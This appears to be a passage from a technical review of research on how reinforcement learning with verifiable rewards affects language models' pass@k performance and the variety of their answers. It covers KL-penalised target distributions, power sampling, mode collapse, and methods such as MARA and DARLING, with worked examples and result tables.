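### Base models overtake after enough attempts

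Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem in six maths benchmarks from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, from Llama 3.1 8B, and from versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The trained models solved more problems with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in coding and visual maths, although most of those starting models had already been through other post-training.

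Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had left out of training.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, so they mostly reweighted solutions the model could already find. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so their main effect was to lose some of those solutions.

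Results on individual problems fit this account. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

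They conclude that the base model sets the limit of what an RLVR model can do. This claim is broader than their results support, since they tested models of up to 32 billion parameters with fairly short training. Pass@k is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is of little help unless something can pick out the correct answer.

### Are the rare solutions lucky guesses?

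AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Language models don't guess uniformly, but they can still reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. A smaller reasoning model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

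To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six clear cases, but six cases are too few to settle the question for the hardest problems. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base model's score on AIME, but they can't explain why base models overtake models trained with reinforcement learning on other tests.

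Results on coding problems also conflict, even though a guess almost never passes the tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Wu and colleagues tested AceReason and Skywork models with 7 billion parameters on a broader set of tasks. AceReason failed on 56 problems that its starting model had solved, and solved 28 that its starting model had not. For Skywork, the counts were 86 and 26.

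### Does longer training add new abilities?

The case that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities rests largely on *ProRL* (2025), which argued that training for long enough expands what a model can solve. *ProRL* started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To keep entropy from collapsing over a long training run, it used separate upper and lower clipping limits, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty, and periodically reset the reference model.

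Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, compared the released models with their starting model question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. The starting model and the second ProRL model both solved the same 2,388 questions. The starting model alone solved another 175, and the ProRL model alone solved another 48.

Puzzles from one collection show all three effects:

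- **Reweighting.** On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.
- **Loss.** On puzzles about counting legs, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%.
- **New ability.** On three tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

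Whether even these last gains count as new depends on the number of attempts, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row may still have a success rate of one in 3,000.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used simple, controlled tasks to test what reinforcement learning can add to a model's abilities. Models first learned from worked examples to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that knew both strategies to choose the suitable one. It also extended known strategies from problems with two to five steps to problems with six to nine, but it did not teach models a strategy that was missing from their examples.

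Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can give a model new solutions. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same maths dataset with either SFT or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems with one attempt at each (40.8% compared with 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (66.9% compared with 55.2%). In Olmo 3, SFT removed most of the variety among answers. These findings are compatible because a teacher's solutions can help a model solve new problems while making its answers to any one problem more alike.

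### Too much training on solved problems

Larger losses on some problems may also hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this is why pass@k falls even though RLVR expands what a model can solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can make success more reliable but can't raise pass@256. It also concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which makes other solutions less likely.

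Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 maths problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The base model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three benchmarks. After two training passes, the trained model solved 70 of these problems at least once, but after 20 passes it solved 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

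The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. Of the 38 gains, 21 rest on a single correct answer. These could easily be chance, because a problem with a very low success rate will often be solved in one set of 256 attempts and not in another. The researchers calculate that chance becomes an unlikely explanation at about five correct answers. Only three of the gains reach that level, compared with 32 of the losses.

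In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. Unlike GRPO, their version penalises the answers in such a group, which shifts probability away from the model's most common mistakes. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. But the base model could already solve some of the training problems, because even on a problem where its pass@256 is 99%, it has an 87% chance of giving eight wrong answers. The training may therefore have made rare solutions more common without creating new ones.

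Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), concentrates training on problems the model has barely solved. For a problem with success rate $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at a rate of

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

BBG averages this over the values of $p$ that are plausible given the eight answers, with $k$ set to 16. A problem with one correct answer gets about a third as much weight as a problem with none, and a problem with four or more gets no weight. BBG builds on W-RF, a method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, so the fairest comparison is with W-RF alone.

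| Benchmark | Pass@1: base | W-RF | BBG | Pass@256: base | W-RF | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 73.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 38.9% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.7% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, BBG gives up one or two points of accuracy and brings pass@256 back to about the base model's level. It clearly exceeds the base model only on AIME, where it solves 19 problems instead of 16, and that result comes from a single training run. The results show that the loss is largely avoidable, but they are weak evidence of new ability. Stopping after five passes also recovered part of the loss.

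### Fewer ways of being right

A model can also still solve every problem but use only one method for each, which pass@k can't detect. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution, or mode, it represents. Rewording an answer never counts as a new mode. In algebra and number puzzles, modes are different routes to the same answer, while in graph colouring and ingredient selection they are different valid answers. The fifth task is writing Python code.

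Counting the distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts would be misleading, because a more accurate model produces more correct answers to count. The researchers instead measure the probability that two correct answers use different modes:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use mode $c$. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four modes. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but 97% of its correct answers use one mode and 1% use each of the other three. The expected number of distinct solutions in eight attempts rises from 0.7 to 1.2, while PCMD falls from 0.75 to 0.06.

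D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five tasks, and PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. The model lost alternative solutions even where its accuracy improved.

Seven leading models from 2026 also produced very little variety in their solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every graph-colouring problem at the third of five difficulty levels, but eight attempts produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. On Python problems with hundreds of known solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four. These tests don't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because the researchers had no base versions of the models for comparison.

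The rewards treat all correct modes equally, but a mode that the model samples more often is reinforced more often, so a small early lead can grow. To counter this, the researchers propose storing one example of each correct mode the first time it appears during training. The model then trains on all the stored examples for a problem with equal weight, alongside its usual reinforcement learning. The researchers call this Re:Max when they combine it with the MaxRL algorithm.

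Averaged over the five tasks, Re:Max raised the pass@8 of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 90% over the GRPO variant and nearly doubled the effective number of modes. Replaying examples in proportion to how often the model had found them gave similar overall accuracy but less variety, so the equal weighting matters for variety. The method can't preserve a solution that the model never samples. It also needs a program that can tell solutions apart, and telling them apart is much harder for essays or characters than for graph colourings.

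### Can better sampling replace reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights what the base model can already do, a different way of sampling from the base model should give similar gains without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling, which strongly favours answers that were already likely under the base model.

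Lowering the temperature does the same to each token separately, which has a different effect. Suppose that opening a solution with "First" leads to one answer, which has a probability of 0.4, while opening with "Let" leads to three answers, which have a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring the token probabilities gives "First" a 31% chance, whereas squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives it a 57% chance, because it leads to the most likely single answer.

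Computing this distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours more probable text. It tries ten rewrites per block and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they also trained with GRPO on maths problems. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

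| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling reproduced 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but low temperature alone reproduced 67%. Much of GRPO's apparent benefit on this test therefore comes from removing randomness that hurts the base model. Power sampling also had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every $k$ above 1, and matched the base model at large $k$. These results are good evidence of reweighting, and they show that accuracy can improve without the model losing solutions.

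*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that power sampling has the same target distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for its answer. Because power sampling doesn't check whether answers are correct, it should work best where the answers the model is more confident in are more likely to be correct.

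Power sampling reproduced much less of the gain on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with base models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so the baseline already included the benefit of a lower temperature. Against this baseline, power sampling reproduced only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, across three pairs of models. It brought no consistent improvement on 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, whereas reinforcement learning almost doubled the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on four years of AIME problems, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampling program may have caused part of the failure, since it produced more repetitive and unfinished answers.

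Zhang and colleagues had more success with a hybrid of the base and trained models. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the trained model's choice. This affected about 4% of tokens and reproduced 90% of the gain on AIME. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, reproduced 35% of the gain.

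With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, so reinforcement learning here mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already find. The hybrid solved 67.5%. This suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy gain while losing less of the base model's variety, though Zhang and colleagues do not take it as proof that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

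## Does the training objective itself ask for a single answer or a single character?

The training objective usually doesn't favour a single answer. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions to each other as before training. A single answer is ideal only if it earns more than the others and the penalty is weak, or if the model already strongly favoured it. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

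### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer to a given prompt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

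where $Z$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To prove this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearrange:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the model towards a fixed target distribution.

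Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong answer gets 0.

| Penalty | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 48.3% | 16.1% | 35.6% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 62.3% | 20.8% | 16.9% |
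| $\beta = 0.1$ | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.007% |

The first correct answer stays three times as likely as the second throughout. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model. This is the distribution we would get by sampling from the original model and discarding every wrong answer. It is the closest to the original model of all the policies that are always correct.

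Typical penalties are weak enough to bring the target very near this limit. With a reward of 1 and the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. If the original model solved a problem once in a million attempts, the ideal policy would solve it more than 99.99% of the time. Real training stops far short of that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point.

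### Reward as evidence

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as the prior. The evidence is a report that a text is optimal, and the likelihood of this report grows exponentially with the text's reward. The updated distribution over texts is $\pi^*$, which training approximates with a neural network. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much weight the evidence carries.

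On this view, reward doesn't favour either of two answers that score the same, just as evidence doesn't favour either of two hypotheses that predict it equally well. This describes the target of training, which an actual run may not reach.

### Without a penalty, the path decides

When $\beta$ is zero, the objective is just the expected reward. Any mixture of correct answers then earns the maximum of 1, and so does a single correct answer given every time, so the objective neither favors nor penalizes collapse. This case is common in practice, and Olmo 3 Think is one example.

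The mixture the model ends up with depends on the updates. In the example above, the average reward is 0.4, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6. Under a basic policy-gradient update, an answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If we treat each answer as a single action with a learning rate of 1, the logits of the two correct answers rise by 0.18 and 0.06. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 3 to about 3.4 in one step, although they earn the same reward. Some other update rules would not change the ratio.

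*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. That is right if one answer earns even slightly more than the rest, because the only way to maximise expected reward is then to give that answer every time. If rewards are exactly equal, the objective permits collapse but doesn't require it.

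### Selecting among three characters

The same arithmetic applies to characters, and it underlies the idea that fine-tuning conditions a model on being a certain kind of speaker. Suppose that a base model writes solutions as one of three characters: a novice 60% of the time, a student 30% and an expert 10%. They solve a typical problem with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If we keep only correct answers, each character's share is multiplied by its success rate and rescaled. The novice's share becomes

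$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.35} \approx 34\%$$

The other rows of the table show what happens if one character has to pass several independent tasks of the same difficulty. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is roughly the number of characters in use.

| Tasks that one character must pass | Novice | Student | Expert | Effective number of characters |
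|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 34% | 43% | 23% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 15% | 46% | 39% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 40% | 55% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 22% | 77% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3% | 97% | 1.1 |

Selecting for one success makes the mixture of characters more even, because the most common character is the least successful, but selecting for ten successes leaves almost only the expert.

The difference depends on whether the tasks share one choice of character. In ordinary RLVR, a program scores each answer separately, and the ideal policy is also separate for each prompt, so the row for one task applies to every prompt, however many there are. The novice would still write about a third of the answers, but all of them would now be correct, unlike a real novice's.

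The lower rows apply when several steps or prompts share one choice of character. One example is a ten-step task in which the model keeps the same character throughout and is rewarded only if every step succeeds. Another is a network where a single internal quantity controls how often the expert appears, whatever the prompt. Each success on one problem would then raise the expert's share on all the others. Ten such updates in a row give the same shares as ten tasks passed by one character.

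Mixed training data wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the novice is best at five of the ten tasks, such as writing convincing beginners' questions, and the success rates on those five are reversed to 0.8 for the novice, 0.5 for the student and 0.2 for the expert. If all ten tasks still share one set of character probabilities, the novice ends with 17%, the student with 80% and the expert with 3%. The student dominates because it does reasonably well on every task, even though it isn't the best at any of them. If the network can choose a character to suit each prompt, it can keep the novice for some tasks and the expert for others.

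Real networks may not store characters as separate components whose shares can be adjusted. Many characters may share a habit, such as checking one's work, so reward could strengthen that habit in all three characters in the example without changing how often each one appears. The example therefore can't predict what a given training run will do. That depends on how much an update on one prompt changes the choice of character on other prompts. Jin and colleagues found that maths training lowered a model's entropy on unrelated prompts, which shows that updates do spread, but they didn't measure character.

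### When the target has a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the ideal policy often has a single peak, with most of its probability on one kind of answer, so that even perfect training would reduce variety. They compare the probabilities of two answers under the target:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

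This gives two ways for one answer to dominate. If rewards differ and the penalty is weak, the second term becomes very large. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two previously equally likely answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus has the same problem. If the rewards are equal, only the first term remains, so an answer that was rare among the correct ones stays rare, whatever the value of $\beta$.

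Graded rewards therefore threaten variety more than pass-or-fail ones do, including variety of character. Suppose a reward model scores answers in the Assistant's voice 0.5 higher than equally helpful answers in another voice. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the Assistant's voice over the other by about 22,000, so in this case the objective itself favours a single character.

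When rewards are equal, the phrase "designed to mode collapse" is too strong. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A model that splits its correct answers 99 to 1 fails that test after ideal training, but it also failed before training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula and concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that was possible before training keeps a nonzero probability. The mathematics is sound in both papers. But an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice, so a guarantee of nonzero probability is of little use.

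### Changing the target

The solution that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target treats all good answers equally. From the answers in a batch that score above a threshold, the program picks the one most likely under the reference model, called the anchor $z$. It then replaces the reward of every other good answer $y$ with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_{ref}(z) - \log \pi_{ref}(y)\bigr)$$

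Answers that were rarer get a larger bonus. If two correct answers had probabilities of 30% and 10% and $\beta = 0.1$, the second gets a bonus 0.11 larger than the first, which is just enough to make their target probabilities equal.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with a model that produced only one number, usually 1, which was initially more likely. With MARA, many runs ended with a model that produced both numbers about equally often.

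Something in the training process besides the objective must have contributed to the collapse in the ordinary runs. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the ideal policy would have kept their original ratio. Some runs even settled on 2, the less likely number.

The results on open-ended requests were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and tested it on creative questions, using a different reward model to judge quality.

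| Model | Quality | Variety of wording | Embedding diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and variety of wording but did not restore the embedding diversity lost in training. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the version with forward KL has a noticeable lead. In a drug design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules on average, but not a wider range of chemical structures. One likely reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, so an unusual wording of a common idea gets the same kind of bonus as an unusual idea.

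Another option is to change the reference model, which also appears in the formula for the target. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function and reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k on maths problems.

### Does the direction of the KL term matter?

KL distance isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$, is reverse KL, and $D_{KL}(\pi_{ref} \,\|\, \pi)$ is forward KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it favours covering one peak of a distribution well, and forward KL as covering all the peaks. Many researchers therefore blame reverse KL for the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for instance, calls forward KL the ideal solution and approximates it within each group of sampled answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

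GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook picture assumes a model too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either measure. With a forward KL penalty, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*_{fwd}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards still keep their original ratio. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities become 70.7%, 23.6% and 5.8%. Compared with reverse KL at the same $\beta$, the forward version keeps many more wrong answers and does nothing for the balance between correct ones.

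Part of the disagreement arises because the papers use KL for two different purposes. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a penalty for differing from the original model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and similar papers use forward KL to pull the model towards a target made of good answers. Adding a forward KL penalty to the reward does not have that effect.

The direction of the KL divergence can also matter if the model can't represent the target. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, where the nine of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match count as correct. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it can't ensure a match by referring back to the first token. With a reverse KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97%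 on just one of them. With still weaker penalties, entropy fell to about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. Other settings of the same small model came much closer to the filtered model, but they scored lower on the objective because they were correct less often.

Real language models can condition on everything they have written, so they are much less limited than this. But learning one reliable answer is still far easier than reproducing the exact proportions of thousands of correct ones, and when the penalty is weak, the single answer scores almost as well.

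Experiments suggest that the direction of the KL penalty has some effect in practice, though not always a helpful one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL gave better results in maths, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

### How the target drifts over long runs

Random noise in training could explain why some models in the experiment with 1 and 2 settled on the less likely number. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally how noise reduces variety. It treats the target of reinforcement learning as the current model's own distribution over correct answers. An ideal update raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which leaves this target unchanged. But a real update relies on a limited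 sample, so it shifts the target slightly, and the next update starts from the shifted target.

These shifts have no preferred direction, but they still lower entropy on average. Suppose a model chooses equally between two correct answers, and noise moves the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal probability. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. After a second random shift of the same size, the split is either back at 50:50 or at 70:30 in favor of one answer, and the average entropy is 0.652. Genetic drift is a similar process in biology, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance.

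Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified procedure in which every answer earns the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the network's weights along each update, which may not hold for a real network. Their lower bound on the expected fall in entropy per step grows with the square of the learning rate and shrinks as the number of sampled answers increases.

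They then gave every answer a reward of −1 while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on school maths problems. Penalising likely answers should raise entropy, and in most steps it did. But in rare steps entropy fell by an unusually large amount, as the theory predicts.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting an average reward makes the updates less noisy. Runs that did this lost entropy more slowly than runs that didn't, and ended with similar rewards. This supports the theory, but it doesn't show how much of the usual collapse comes from noise and how much from updates favouring likely tokens. If noise matters, a model could lose one of two equally successful characters by chance, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

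Huang and colleagues also separate the loss of good answers from the loss of mistakes. If a model is correct with probability $\rho$, the entropy of its answers is

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho) H^{-}$$

where $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among correct and wrong answers, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, which is at most 0.69. In their experiments, $H^{-}$ was usually several times as large as $H^{+}$. With invented values of 200 and 50, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would reduce total entropy from about 170 to 80 without changing the variety of correct answers. This may partly explain the close relationship between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found. It also means that entropy is a fair measure of lost variety only between models that are about equally accurate.

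Their remedy, conditional KL, penalises changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers but leaves the model free to lower the probability of wrong ones. It compares the rise in each correct answer's log-probability since training began with the average rise, and penalises only the difference. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this kept about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the training data, models with no penalty did best on problems similar to those they had trained on but collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 set, where conditional KL preserved more pass@k. The experiments used one small model and a single random seed, so they are only early evidence that the method works.

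## Which rewards and objectives keep behaviour varied?

The most relevant evidence so far is for rewards that favour differences in meaning. One such method, DARLING, produced models that wrote better and gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary GRPO. A second family of methods trains a model to match a whole distribution of good answers, but researchers have tested it mostly on maths and code. Supervised training on human answers can also correct a lack of variety, and asking for variety in the prompt restores some of it.

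### Rewarding differences in meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING), which works like GRPO until the scoring step.

1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or checker scores the quality of each.
2. A classifier decides, for every pair of answers, whether the two are equivalent in meaning.
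3. The program calculates each answer's diversity, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.
4. It multiplies quality by diversity and computes the advantages from the products.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", so the classifier treats them as equivalent. The others are a good joke about counting from zero and a weak one about coffee. The table omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as DARLING does, to make the advantages comparable.

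| Joke | Quality | GRPO advantage | Diversity | Quality × diversity | DARLING advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bug joke | 0.8 | +0.10 | 2/3 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Second bug joke | 0.8 | +0.10 | 2/3 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Counting from zero | 0.8 | +0.10 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.23 |
| Coffee | 0.4 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.17 |

GRPO rewards all three good jokes equally, so the two bug jokes together get twice as much reinforcement as the counting joke. DARLING favours the counting joke and slightly discourages the other two. The coffee joke is just as distinctive but still loses because its quality is too low. In maths, a wrong answer scores zero, so being unusual can't help it. The multiplication only makes sense for non-negative scores, since multiplying a negative score by two thirds would raise it.

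This rule can stop one idea from taking over. Suppose two ideas are equally good and the model uses the first with probability $p$. On average, an answer based on the first idea differs from a share $1-p$ of the others, and one based on the second differs from a share $p$. The rarer idea therefore gets a higher reward, so training pushes the split towards 50:50. If the ideas have qualities of 1 and 0.8, the balance point is about 56:44, whereas maximising quality alone would favour using the first idea every time. Bad ideas still disappear. When two ideas of quality 1 each appear half the time, each gets a reward of 0.5, while a third idea of quality 0.4 can get at most 0.4.

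All this depends on the classifier. For open-ended requests, Li and colleagues trained a small network on human judgements of 1,000 pairs of answers. It matched human judgements on 78% of 100 further pairs, beating GPT-4o and o1-mini. For maths, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label whether two solutions used different strategies, then trained a classifier on those labels. This classifier reached 89% accuracy, measured against a model's judgements rather than a mathematician's.

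### Results in writing and mathematics

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real chatbot users, and a reward model scored the quality of the answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o rated above GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length. It also shows a creative writing rating, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's comparisons of pieces written for 32 prompts, and the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite different responses.

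| Model | Training | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Before | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

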